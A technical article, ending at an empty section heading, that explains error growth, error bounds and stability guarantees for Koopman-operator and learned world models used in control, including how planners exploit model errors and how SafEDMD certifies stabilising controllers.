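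z₁⁺ = 0.8z₁ + 0.2z₂
z₂⁺ = −0.003 + 0.192z₁ + 0.674z₂

The real system has an equilibrium at x = 1, so from there both coordinates should stay at 1. After one step, the model correctly predicts z₁ = 1, so a check of the one-step forecast of x would find no error. But it also predicts z₂ = 0.86, and no real state has these two coordinates. In the second step, the wrong square lowers the predicted state to 0.97. The prediction falls to 0.62 after ten steps and eventually settles near −0.03, although the real state has not moved.

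Schurig, van Goor and colleagues (2026), in *On Data-Driven Unbiased Predictors using the Koopman Operator*, describe this growth in general. Let e_t be the difference between the true and the predicted lifted state after t steps, and let d_t be the error the model would make in the next step if it started from the true lifted state. Then

e_{t+1} = A e_t + d_t

Each step of a forecast multiplies the accumulated error by the matrix A and adds a new error. In the example, A shrinks old errors over time, but each step still adds a new one. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that if A has an eigenvalue larger than one in magnitude, even small one-step errors can grow until a long forecast is useless. The paper avoids this accumulation by fitting a separate map for each number of steps ahead, so the model never uses its own output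 as input, but this requires more data.

Schurig and colleagues keep a single matrix and remove the average error. If the dictionary includes the constant function, EDMD makes the average of d₀ over the training data zero. After one step, the trajectories are at other states, where the average of d₁ need not be zero, so the multi-step forecast can become biased. Their method requires A to map the average lifted state at each time to the average at the next, up to a chosen horizon, and uses the remaining freedom to reduce the variance. The method did better than standard EDMD in simulations. Errors on individual trajectories can still be large if they cancel in the average.

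### Reprojection and its limits

Reprojection restores the lost relations by replacing the predicted lifted state with one that corresponds to an actual state. The simplest version reads the state from the coordinates and recomputes all the other functions from it. In the example, it sets z₂ = z₁² after every step, which makes the forecast exact because the next value of x was already in the dictionary.

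Other versions find the real state whose lifted form is closest to the prediction, giving less weight to coordinates that the model predicts poorly. According to Schurig and colleagues, one such weighting gives the most likely state if the residuals are Gaussian. *Shaping the Koopman dictionary by learning on the Grassmannian* (2025) shows that lifted predictions depend on the basis chosen for a space, but predictions of the state do not if one recovers the state using the matrix that links the basis to the state coordinates.

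In the example, reprojection turns the model back into the original nonlinear system, z₁⁺ = 0.8z₁ + 0.2z₁². An engineer who reprojects at every step gets better forecasts but loses the linear model that was the reason for lifting the state. The simplest version of reprojection also can't correct errors in the state coordinates, because it uses them unchanged. Reprojection requires a dictionary that distinguishes all the states, since otherwise there is no unique state to return to.

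How often to reproject is an empirical matter. *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (2023) finds that neural-network models give better long forecasts with periodic reprojection than with none or with reprojection at every step. Without reprojection, the models could not reproduce switching between several fixed points. In *Data-Driven Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Robots Based on a Bilinear Koopman Realization* (2024), a model of a wheeled robot with reprojection at every step had maximum errors below 5 centimetres and 8 degrees after one second (20 steps). It was usually slightly more accurate than the robot's nominal model for velocity and orientation, but the nominal model was more accurate for position at longer prediction times.

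Another option is to reproject only when the forecast becomes too uncertain. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) does this for the chaotic Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection. After each reprojection, the stated uncertainty covers only what has accumulated since then, not the uncertainty of the whole forecast.

### Measuring the error from data

We can estimate how far a model is from the true operator K from data, even though K is unknown. Each recorded successor y = F(x) gives the exact value of Kg at x, which is g(y). Averages of products of these values estimate the inner products between functions in the image space KV, without first projecting the functions onto V.

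*Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems* (2021) introduced residual dynamic mode decomposition (residual DMD), which uses these averages to check eigenvalues. An eigenfunction φ of K satisfies Kφ = λφ, so each step multiplies its value by the eigenvalue λ. The finite EDMD matrix always has eigenvalues, but some may correspond to nothing in the real system. For each candidate, residual DMD computes the residual ‖Kφ − λφ‖, with φ scaled so that ‖φ‖ = 1. If the residual is ε, the prediction λⁿφ for n steps ahead has an error of order nε. A large residual shows that a candidate is suspect, which the EDMD matrix alone would not reveal.

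Conradie, Boullé and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning*, use the same averages to compute all the principal angles between V and KV. Each angle has a corresponding principal observable, which is a combination of dictionary functions. If the angle is small, the model predicts that observable well. The method keeps only the observables with small angles. The usual alternative, truncating a singular value decomposition, keeps the directions in which the lifted data vary most, whether or not the model predicts them well.

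On a lightly damped Duffing oscillator, with 1,000 samples and 100 polynomial functions, about 60 of the angles were small. Reducing the model by angles gave better short-term forecasts than reducing it to the same size the usual way, but the two were comparable over longer times. The lack of a long-term advantage is unsurprising, because the angles compare V with its image after only one step. On the Lorenz system, reduction by angles came close to full accuracy with about half the functions, whereas the usual reduction needed nearly all of them. The angles are uninformative if the dictionary consists of one observable and its successive future values, because every angle except the last is then zero by construction.

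For forecasts over n steps, Conradie and colleagues prove a bound. Let g be in V, and let Q take a function to its part perpendicular to V. Then

‖Kⁿg − (PK)ⁿg‖ ≤ Σ ‖(PK)ʲ‖ · ‖QKⁿ⁻ʲg‖, summed over j = 0, …, n − 1

Each term measures a part of the function that has left the space and the most that the model can amplify it over the remaining j steps. The bound is exact for some systems, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. It contains the unknown functions Kⁿ⁻ʲg, which the computable version replaces with an approximation based on the model. For one step, the computable version matches the bound apart from sampling error. For several steps, it can fall below the true error, as it did in some tests, so it is not a strict guarantee. The bound also limits the average error over states rather than the error at a particular state. A kernel version gives bounds at individual states,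 again with approximations, but these bounds were looser in the tests.

In harder cases the bounds are very pessimistic. For a simulated cavity flow with 144,000 variables, the bound was more than ten times the true error. Conradie and colleagues therefore also compute an expected error. They replace the worst-case amplification with an average over random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, and they treat the error contributions from different steps as random functions of the same kind. For the cavity flow, this estimate stayed close to the true error throughout, and a band of three standard deviations contained the true error most of the time. However, the estimate treats projection errors as random draws, which they are not, and the user has to choose how the Gaussian process spreads its variance.

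The same pattern appeared for Pluto and its five moons. The model learned from 80 years of daily positions and velocities, taken from computed orbits fitted to observations, and then predicted 72 further ten-day intervals. The strict bound was about ten times too large, while the expected error followed the true error closely. The match was less close for individual positions and velocities. Conradie and colleagues also used the bounds to choose the shape of the dictionary functions, so they didn't need to set aside validation data. None of these tests involved a control input.

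### What no algorithm can learn from data

Better diagnostics do not guarantee that more data will eventually reveal the true eigenvalues. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, in *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*, consider the approximate point spectrum of K. This is the set of numbers λ for which some observables of size one make ‖Kφ − λφ‖ as small as one likes. They prove that no sequence of algorithms converges to it for every system in either of two classes, even with unlimited, noise-free data:

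- continuous, invertible systems on a disk that preserve area
- smooth, invertible systems on an interval, with fixed bounds on their derivatives

Randomised algorithms don't escape the result, since none of them can guarantee convergence throughout the class with a probability above 50 percent.

The proof constructs adversarial systems, which make an algorithm fail by behaving in a way that its data so far do not reveal. On the disk, averages over data may converge arbitrarily slowly, so the algorithm cannot tell when it has enough data. On the interval, it is hard to distinguish temporary behaviour from behaviour that remains in the long run. The theorem is about whole classes of systems, so it doesn't imply that a particular oscillator is unlearnable. It concerns spectra rather than forecasts over a fixed number of steps.

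The problem becomes solvable if the system preserves volume and the user knows a bound on how fast F can change between nearby states. For this case, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that converges and reports error bounds. With only one of these two conditions, learning the spectrum requires two successive limits, for example first letting the amount of data go to infinity for a fixed dictionary and then enlarging the dictionary. Continuous systems in general require three. The order of the limits matters, and there is no universal rule for choosing the dictionary size for a given amount of data. *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves similar impossibility results for kernel spaces, where evaluating the kernel directly typically removes the need for one limit.

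EDMD lacks even these guarantees. When Colbrook and colleagues tested it on the Duffing oscillator, spurious eigenvalues persisted as the dictionary grew. Their own algorithm converged with the same data and dictionary functions.

Exact eigenvalues are harder to find than the approximate spectrum. Even for smooth, invertible, volume-preserving systems on a torus, no algorithm can determine in a single limit whether K has any eigenvalue other than 1. Colbrook and colleagues connect this with the difficulty of training neural networks to find a few coordinates in which the motion is linear. They recommend looking for approximate eigenfunctions and checking the residual of each. Applied to satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021, this check identified 17 reliable eigenvalues among many spurious ones.

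## Why can a model that predicts well on its data fail under the controller built on it?

Invariance proximity, the training loss and most other error measures for Koopman models are averages over a distribution of states, usually the one that produced the data. A controller changes which states the system visits, and the model's error in those states can be far larger than the average. This happens with any kind of learned model, and most of the experiments on it use neural networks.

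### A small average error in the wrong place

Suppose a model is exact on 99 percent of the recorded states and off by 1 on the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.01, so its root-mean-square error is 0.1. But if the controller keeps the system in the states where the model is wrong, the prediction error is 1 at every step.

For example, let the model be x⁺ = x + u, with the controller u = −0.5x, which halves the state at each step according to the model. The real system behaves the same way except when x is between 1.9 and 2.1, where an unmodelled effect adds 1. If the recorded states cover the range from −10 to 10 evenly, 1 percent of them lie in this band and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. Inside the band the real closed loop is

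x⁺ = 0.5x + 1

which maps the band into itself, so a state that enters never leaves and settles at 2. States between 3.8 and 4.2 enter after one step and states between 7.6 and 8.4 after two. In total, 7 percent of the starting states in the range end up at 2 instead of 0. A test on 100 random states would miss the band altogether 37 percent of the time.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let ν be the distribution of states and inputs in the data, and let ε be the model's average error under ν, measured as the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state. For a controller π, let c(π) be the largest factor by which π visits any state and input more often than ν does. If π̂ is the controller designed on the model, then for any other controller π

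J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + ε_opt + ½(c(π̂) + c(π)) · H · ε

Here J is the expected total cost, with a cost t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for some γ below 1. ε_opt is how much lower J is for π than for π̂ on the model, and H = γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of possible costs per step. For some systems the two sides are equal, so the bound cannot be tightened in general.

With γ = 0.9, H is 90C. If ε = 0.01 and both controllers visit each state exactly as often as it appears in the data, the error term is 0.9C. If π̂ instead always stays in a region that holds 1 percent of the data, c(π̂) is at least 100 and the error term rises to about 45C. Total costs can differ by at most 10C, so the bound is then uninformative. If π̂ reaches states absent from the data, c(π̂) is infinite.

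The factor c(π) is unavoidable, since no method can compete with a controller whose states it has never sampled. The factor c(π̂) is harder to deal with because it depends on a controller that doesn't exist when the engineer collects the data.

### Average bounds and uniform bounds

An L² bound limits the root-mean-square error over a distribution, while a uniform (L∞) bound limits the error at every state and input in a region. An L² bound can support a guarantee about average cost, as in the theorem above. But a Lyapunov proof requires V to decrease at every state the closed loop can reach, so the error bound must hold at each of those states.

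In the example, a uniform error bound of 1 per step correctly guarantees that the state eventually stays within about 2 of the target, because the loop otherwise halves deviations at each step. The trapped states end up in that range. Using the root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the same calculation would give an incorrect bound of 0.2. Proving that the state reaches the target itself requires an error bound that also shrinks to zero there.

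Safety proofs have the same requirement. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates that prove safety through a condition on individual states, which avoids checking every trajectory. At every point on the boundary of the safe set, some permitted input must keep the system from leaving. The proof fails if model error makes such an input appear to exist at even one boundary point where there is none.

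Strässer and colleagues report that, for EDMD with a fixed dictionary, the known bounds on the full error, including projection error, hold only on average, in the L² sense, whereas kernel versions have uniform bounds. The difference matters less if the dictionary is exactly invariant, because there is then no projection error.

### How much data a uniform bound takes

An engineer can measure the model's error only at the recorded points, and bounding it between them requires an assumption about how quickly it can change. If the error is at most e₀ at the recorded points and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it is at most e₀ + Lh everywhere in the region, where h is the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest recorded one. In the example, the error jumps at the edges of the band, so the assumption fails.

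Halving the fill distance in d dimensions takes about 2ᵈ times as many points. A grid with ten values per coordinate has 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six. Inputs count as coordinates, so a drone with 12 state variables and four rotor speeds would need 10¹⁶ points. Smoothness reduces the amount of data needed. Mezić and colleagues give bounds for kernel EDMD proportional to h to the power k + ½, where h is the fill distance and k measures smoothness. With k = 1 and six dimensions, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 64 times if the bound were proportional to h.

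Average errors take much less data to estimate than uniform error bounds. With N independent test points, the uncertainty of the estimated mean squared error shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension, so an average error is easy to report even when a uniform bound is impractical to obtain.

The data may also fail to cover the inputs, because recordings often come from a system that already has a controller. For example, if the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u is recorded under the feedback u = −0.7x, every record satisfies x⁺ = 0.5x, apart from noise. A model in which the state halves at each step and the input has no effect fits these data as well as the true model does. A controller designed on this model to save control effort would apply no input, and the real state would grow by 20 percent a step.

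Structural assumptions can replace dense data coverage. If the system really is linear, data in a few independent directions determine its matrices, and a bound on the error in them limits the prediction error throughout any bounded region. Ross and Bagnell point out that the textbook methods for sufficiently exciting a system rely on the true system being in the model class.

### Why planners find the errors

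A planner searches for the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose all the plans it compares have the same real cost, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of 10 predictions is then about 1.5 too low on average, and the lowest of 300 is about 2.9 too low. The predicted cost of the chosen plan is therefore too low on average even though the model is unbiased, and comparing more plans increases the error. This is harmless when the plans are equally good, but if some are much worse than others and the errors are large enough to hide this, the planner may choose one of the worse plans.

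Model errors also tend to be largest where data are scarce. Ross and Bagnell note that if a model underestimates costs in a rarely sampled region, the design step steers the controller into that region. This is usually called model exploitation, a term that became established around 2018 and 2019, although the concern is older.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an imperfect model is almost inevitably exploitable, meaning that some controller has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real system. The result covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and any set of controllers that allows small changes of action probabilities in every direction. Under these conditions, a model is exploitable unless it gives exactly the same ranking of controllers as the real system, or all controllers have equal value in one of the two. Restricting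 the set to nearly optimal controllers does not prevent this. However, the theorem guarantees only that some pair is in the wrong order, and the difference in value may be negligible.

A second theorem in the same paper limits the size of such reversals. Let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and the true next-state distribution. This distance is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event, so δ ranges from 0 to 1. No pair of controllers is then in the wrong order by more than ε under both the model and reality, as long as

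1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective planning horizon in steps. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001. Since δ is the worst case over all states and actions, a small average error isn't enough to satisfy the condition.

### Accuracy and reward in small neural-network models

Model-based reinforcement learning alternates between fitting a model to experience and using it to choose actions that earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether more accurate models lead to better control. They collected 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared how well each model predicted the next state, measured by likelihood, with the reward its planner earned. Models that predicted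 better on states from expert runs tended to earn higher reward, but accuracy on states from the whole state space had no clear relation to reward. One would expect this if the errors that matter for control are those along the paths a good controller takes.

They then searched for a model that predicts well but leads to poor control. They started from a cart-pole model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and changed only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood improved slightly. The experiment shows that such models exist close to good ones, but not that ordinary training finds them.

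Giving more weight to training data near the best trajectory improved control when there was little data, but this requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Using data too close to the trajectory also made control worse, because the model was then inaccurate as soon as the cart strayed from it.

### Longer searches, worse plans

More recent experiments use world models, large neural networks that predict what a camera or other sensors will record. A latent world model makes its predictions in a compressed representation of the image. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied three released latent world models with a standard planner, the cross-entropy method. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a goal image, fits a new distribution to them and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues executed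 the current plan in the simulator after every iteration.

In a task called Wall, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The plan's success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56 percent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that some iteration had solved. To see why, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from an iteration and compared their predicted and real costs. At iteration 10, on average 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the real cost. At iteration 20 only 44 percent did, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

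They traced the large effect on this task to the training data. In the images the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model had a normal validation loss but predicted only half the true movement for each action. When the planner searched longer, it exploited this error by choosing oversized actions, which caused control to fail. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the final success rate to 82 percent.

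In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. Ordinary benchmarks can hide these failures because they allow replanning. The released protocol for Wall, for example, stops each search after 10 iterations, and with a second plan the success rate was 88 percent.

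A model's predictions can be much more reliable for a controller that was not optimised against it. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two policies (the usual word for controllers in reinforcement learning) on three tasks, running each policy 120 times per task in a learned environment and 120 times on a real robot. Across the six policy-task pairs, the correlation between success rates in the two settings was 0.97. Six pairs are few, but the result suggests that a model can be good enough to compare existing controllers before anyone uses it to train new ones.

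When a policy is trained inside a learned model, its success in the model can stop matching its success in the actual environment. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies for robot arms inside a video model with about 5 billion parameters. Success in the generated videos kept rising while success in the actual environment lagged behind. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same problem, in which false predictions bias the reward and training reinforces actions that succeed only in the model.

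### Restricting the search

The simplest remedy is to search less. Stopping the search at its best iteration raises success on Wall from 39 to 56 percent, but the engineer needs real trials to find out when to stop. Keeping every action within the range of the training data gave 52 percent success on Wall but lowered success on the two other tasks where Tian and colleagues tried it. Actions that are each within that range can still form a sequence that the model predicts badly.

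*Back on Track* (2026) draws candidate actions from a distribution centred on an existing policy's actions, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation. *CriticJEPA* (2026) goes further and uses the world model mainly to evaluate proposed plans, making only short corrections to them. Both assume that the proposals are already close to a good plan.

Tian and colleagues instead add a consistency check to the search. A small network takes each pair of consecutive predicted states and infers the sum of the five actions between them. The planner penalises plans whose actions have a different sum. Success on Wall rose to 76 percent without corrected data. The check assumes that the two states determine this sum. On an arm task with more complicated dynamics, success rose only from 37 to 41 percent, and planners that had lost few problems did not improve significantly.

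### Pessimism and ensembles

Pessimism means adding a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost. Let Ĵ(π) be the predicted cost of a plan or controller π, and suppose the penalty p(π) is at least as large as the gap between predicted and real cost. If π̂ minimises Ĵ + p, then for every π

J(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + p(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π) + p(π) ≤ J(π) + 2p(π)

The first step holds because the penalty is valid for π̂, the second because π̂ is the minimiser, and the third because the penalty is valid for π. π̂ is therefore nearly as good as any alternative with a small penalty. The model may be poor elsewhere, provided that the penalty is large there. MOReL, a 2020 method discussed in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, applies this idea by sending highly uncertain transitions to an absorbing state, which the system can never leave.

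The argument again needs a penalty that is valid for every plan the planner might choose, although the penalty may be a loose bound where data are scarce. The data must also cover at least one good plan. Otherwise, every good plan has a large penalty and the guarantee is weak.

In practice the penalty often comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained with different starting weights or different samples of the data. Where their predictions differ, at least some of them must be wrong. But models that share a wrong assumption can all make the same wrong prediction. If many engineers fit straight lines to the cubic system from the first section, using separate samples from the same distribution of states, their slopes all converge to the same biased value as the samples grow, so the differences between the models shrink but the bias remains.

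On Wall, penalising disagreement among five models raised success from 39 to 61 percent, well short of the 82 percent achieved with corrected data. The models probably shared part of the error caused by the wrong position labels, so their disagreement would understate it.

### Collecting data under the new controller

The most direct answer to a shift in the visited states is to record data there. Ross and Bagnell alternate between designing a controller on the current model and refitting the model to all data so far. In each round, half of the new samples come from running the current controller and half from a fixed exploration distribution ν. For the best controller in the resulting sequence, the bound becomes

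J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + ε_opt + c(π) · H · (ε_model + ε_regret)

where ε_opt is now an average over the rounds. The factor c(π̂) has gone. The term ε_model is the lowest average error that any model in the class achieves on the combined data, and ε_regret goes to zero as the rounds continue, given a suitable fitting method. The true system need not belong to the model class, but some model in the class must predict well on the states that the controllers visit. The exploration data must also cover the states that a good controller would visit.

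Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four inputs. One version of the hovering task included a delay that the linear models could not represent. In each version, designing a controller from a single batch of data worked well with only one of three data sources, while the iterative method worked with all three. A variant that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved at first and then stopped improving, which they attribute to a lack of exploration.

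In robot experiments, Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of adding data from the effect of collecting it with a partly trained policy. Training the policy with a video model built from 1,500 recordings of the original policy raised average success on two sets of simulated tasks from 50 to 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised success only to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 recordings of the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent. World-VLA-Loop, a method described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), also feeds recordings of the updated policy back into the model.

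This remedy requires running controllers on the real system before anyone can guarantee that they work. In the hovering tests, Ross and Bagnell could easily end simulated training runs that strayed too far from the target, but a real helicopter would need a backup controller or a run-time monitor. Their theorem also concerns expected cost, so guaranteeing stability from every starting state still requires a uniform bound.

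## Can a controller built on an approximately invariant model be guaranteed to stabilise the real system?

Most engineers who control a nonlinear system with a Koopman model ignore the model's error. They fit the linear model z⁺ = Az + Bu to lifted data, where z = Ψ(x), and then apply a standard linear method such as model predictive control or the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). LQR finds the feedback u = Kz that minimises the sum over time of zᵀQz + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight deviations and control effort.

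Controllers built on approximately invariant models often work in practice. Strässer and colleagues' survey lists drones and soft robots among the systems that engineers have modelled and controlled this way, and it calls the practical results remarkable given the theoretical limits of linear models. Feedback helps because it corrects part of the model's error at each step, as in the scalar example of the first section.

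### A pendulum that the linear design fails to balance

Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2024), in *SafEDMD*, give a simple example of failure. A motor has to balance a pendulum in its upright position, θ = 0. The motion follows

θ̈ = 9.81 sin θ − 0.01 θ̇ + u

They drew 6,000 samples with θ and θ̇ spread evenly between −2 and 10, recorded the state 0.01 seconds after each one with errors of up to 0.01, and used the dictionary (θ, θ̇, sin θ). An LQR controller with Q and R equal to the identity matrix did not stabilise the upright position, and its behaviour depended strongly on the choice of Q and R. *Koopman-based feedback design with stability guarantees*, an earlier paper by the same group (Strässer, Schaller and colleagues, 2023), reports the same failure with 15,000 samples.

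The cause is probably how the model treats sin θ. Its true rate of change is θ̇ cos θ, which is about θ̇ near the upright position. But the samples cover almost two full turns, over which cos θ averages to nearly zero. With unlimited data, half at input 0 and half at input 1, the linear fit captures only about a tenth of the effect of θ̇ on sin θ near the upright position. It also gives the input a direct effect on sin θ that does not exist. The LQR controller for this model pushes back with a torque of about 7 per radian of tilt, less than the 9.81 from gravity, so the pendulum falls. Penalising control effort less would lead to a stronger push, which fits the reported sensitivity to Q and R. The example proves that the method can fail on an easy system, but it doesn't show how often it fails in practice.

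### Errors that shrink with the state

To guarantee stability, the design has to account for the error. Let the model be bilinear, since a linear one generally misrepresents the input, and write the difference between model and reality as a residual r:

Ψ(x⁺) = AΨ(x) + B₀u + u₁B₁Ψ(x) + … + u_mB_mΨ(x) + r(x, u)

This equation is exact, because r contains everything the model gets wrong. A proportional error bound limits r by

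‖r(x, u)‖ ≤ c_x‖Ψ(x)‖ + c_u‖u‖

for all states and inputs in some region. The functions in Ψ are zero at the target state x = 0, so the permitted error vanishes when the system is at rest there.

Suppose the feedback u = KΨ(x) makes the model shrink the lifted state to at most ρ times its size at every step. On the real system the residual can add at most c_x‖Ψ(x)‖ + c_u‖K‖‖Ψ(x)‖, so

‖Ψ(x⁺)‖ ≤ (ρ + c_x + c_u‖K‖) · ‖Ψ(x)‖

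If the factor in brackets is below 1, the lifted state goes to zero, and so does the state itself, provided that Ψ contains the state coordinates. With ρ = 0.8 and c_x = c_u = 0.05, a gain of ‖K‖ = 2 gives a factor of 0.95. The real loop is then certain to halve deviations within 14 steps, compared with 4 steps in the model. Raising the gain to ‖K‖ = 4 gives 1.05, so the controller fails the test even if it makes the model contract just as fast. The real loop may still be stable, since the calculation assumes that the error always acts in the worst direction.

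The cubic system from the first section, x⁺ = ax + 0.1x³ + u, shows what such a bound can achieve. A straight line fitted to data with standard deviation s has the residual

r = (0.1x² − 0.3s²) · x

The controller cancels the predicted motion, so ρ = 0, and the model predicts the input's effect correctly, so c_u = 0. The test therefore requires only that |0.1x² − 0.3s²| stays below 1. For s = 1 this holds when |x| < 3.6, which is exactly the region where the controller works. For s = 2 both the test and the controller fail even for the smallest deviations. The proportional bound does not assume that the system is linear, but computing it requires knowing the cubic term.

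A constant bound ‖r‖ ≤ ε gives a weaker result. The inequality becomes ‖Ψ(x⁺)‖ ≤ ρ‖Ψ(x)‖ + ε, which guarantees only that the lifted state approaches a ball of radius ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the radius is 0.25. The system x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.05 settles at 0.25, so a constant bound cannot guarantee a smaller radius.

A model fitted with ordinary EDMD may not satisfy any proportional bound on the residual. In the example with x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.2x², the fitted model predicted −0.003 for the square of the next state when the system was at rest at 0. The true value is 0, so the residual there is 0.003, but a proportional bound would require it to be zero.

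### SafEDMD step by step

SafEDMD, short for stability- and certificate-oriented EDMD, forces the model to be exact at the target and then designs a controller for all systems within a proportional error bound. It applies to systems ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + g_m(x)u_m that stay at x = 0 when the input is zero. The computer holds the input constant over each sampling interval of length Δt.

The first step is to choose a dictionary that contains the constant 1, the state coordinates, and further functions that are zero at the target.

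The engineer then records one set of transitions with all inputs at 0, and one more set for each input, with that input at 1 and the others at 0. The input never changes within a set, so the system behaves like one without inputs. The starting states have to be independent random draws.

The third step fits the model by least squares. With one input, the data at u = 0 give a matrix A with Ψ(x⁺) ≈ AΨ(x), and the data at u = 1 give a vector b and a matrix B̂ with Ψ(x⁺) ≈ b + B̂Ψ(x). The first fit has no constant term, so the model predicts that the system stays at rest. Interpolating between the two gives

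Ψ(x⁺) ≈ AΨ(x) + u · [b + (B̂ − A)Ψ(x)]

which is bilinear. Even with a perfect dictionary the interpolation is only approximate at inputs other than 0 and 1, but the resulting error shrinks like Δt².

The fourth step bounds the error. Strässer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the part of the error due to learning has a proportional bound with constants of order 1/√(δd) + Δt² for d samples. Reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes a hundred times as much data. Under the logarithmic bound for linear systems in the first section, the same reduction took only twice as much.

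The last step designs the controller by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation in which the constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. The product of u and Ψ(x) makes the problem nonlinear. To get around this, the method treats the Ψ(x) in the product as an unknown vector somewhere in an ellipsoid that the engineer chooses beforehand. It treats r as any error that satisfies the bound. The program then searches for a matrix P and a controller for which

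V(x) = Ψ(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ Ψ(x)

falls at every step, whatever the unknown vector and the error are. It also requires every state with V(x) ≤ 1 to lift to a point in the ellipsoid. A trajectory that starts in this region never leaves it, so the assumption about the ellipsoid continues to hold.

For one input, the controller has the form u = KΨ(x)/(1 − K_wΨ(x)). If the program has a solution and the error bound is correct, this controller stabilises the real system from every state in the region, both at the sampling times and between them. For the pendulum, the fit and the design together took at most a couple of seconds on a laptop. The computation needed for the design grows with the sixth power of the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary multiplies it by 64.

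### The missing bound on projection error

The learning theorem compares the fitted model with the best model on the dictionary, not with the real system. The rest of the residual is projection error, and SafEDMD assumes a proportional bound on it too. An invariant dictionary meets this assumption trivially, but such dictionaries are rare. The 2023 version of the method assumes invariance. *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (Strässer, Berberich and colleagues, 2024) describes proportional bounds on the projection error as a challenging problem for future research.

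The published examples therefore use assumed constants, and in several cases one can check them. One example is

ẋ₁ = −2x₁
ẋ₂ = x₂ − x₁² + u

The functions x₁, x₂ and x₂ − 0.2x₁² span an invariant space. To make the test more realistic, Strässer and colleagues added x₁x₂ in both their 2023 and 2024 papers. Its rate of change is −x₁x₂ − x₁³ + x₁u, and the dictionary does not contain x₁³. For samples spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, the closest function to x₁³ in the dictionary's span is 0.6x₁. Near the target, x₁³ is negligible, which leaves an error of 0.6|x₁|, so c_x has to be at least about 0.6. Strässer and colleagues assumed 0.01 in 2023 and 0.1 in 2024, the latter being the largest value for which the older, more conservative design had a solution. Neither guarantee therefore holds, even though only one function breaks the dictionary's invariance.

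In the discrete-time version of this example, with Δt = 0.01, the same projection error requires a c_x of at least about 0.0058. The assumed value of 0.006 is therefore possible, but it leaves almost no room for the estimation error from 200 samples per input.

The pendulum in the 2023 paper is a worse case. With θ near 0 and no input, sin θ changes at the rate θ̇, but the fitted model predicts 0.13θ̇. The error of 0.87|θ̇| is more than 40 times the assumed bound of 0.02|θ̇|. The model also predicts that an input of 1 changes sin θ at a rate of 1.12 when the pendulum is upright and at rest, but the true rate is 0.

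Here the wrong constant has consequences. The paper prints four controllers for the pendulum, each with a region in which it is supposed to guarantee stability. For small deviations, the second one is

u ≈ −5.24θ − 6.55θ̇

Gravity contributes +9.81θ, so a net torque of 4.57θ still pushes the pendulum away from upright. Unless the printed coefficients contain an error, small deviations double about every 1.1 seconds, and the "guaranteed" controller does not stabilise the pendulum. The paper shows no trajectories for this controller. Strässer and colleagues simulated the last two controllers, which come from an improved choice of the ellipsoid, and both stabilised the pendulum. One of them counters gravity with a torque of 9.93 per radian, only about 1 percent more than gravity's 9.81.

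The recorded data can expose such mistakes, because each transition gives one value of r. A single noise-free sample with ‖r‖ above c_x‖Ψ(x)‖ + c_u‖u‖ proves that the assumed constants are too small. For the pendulum, any sample taken near the upright position at moderate speed would have been enough. Samples that satisfy the bound don't prove that it holds at the states between them.

### The data used and the data the theory demands

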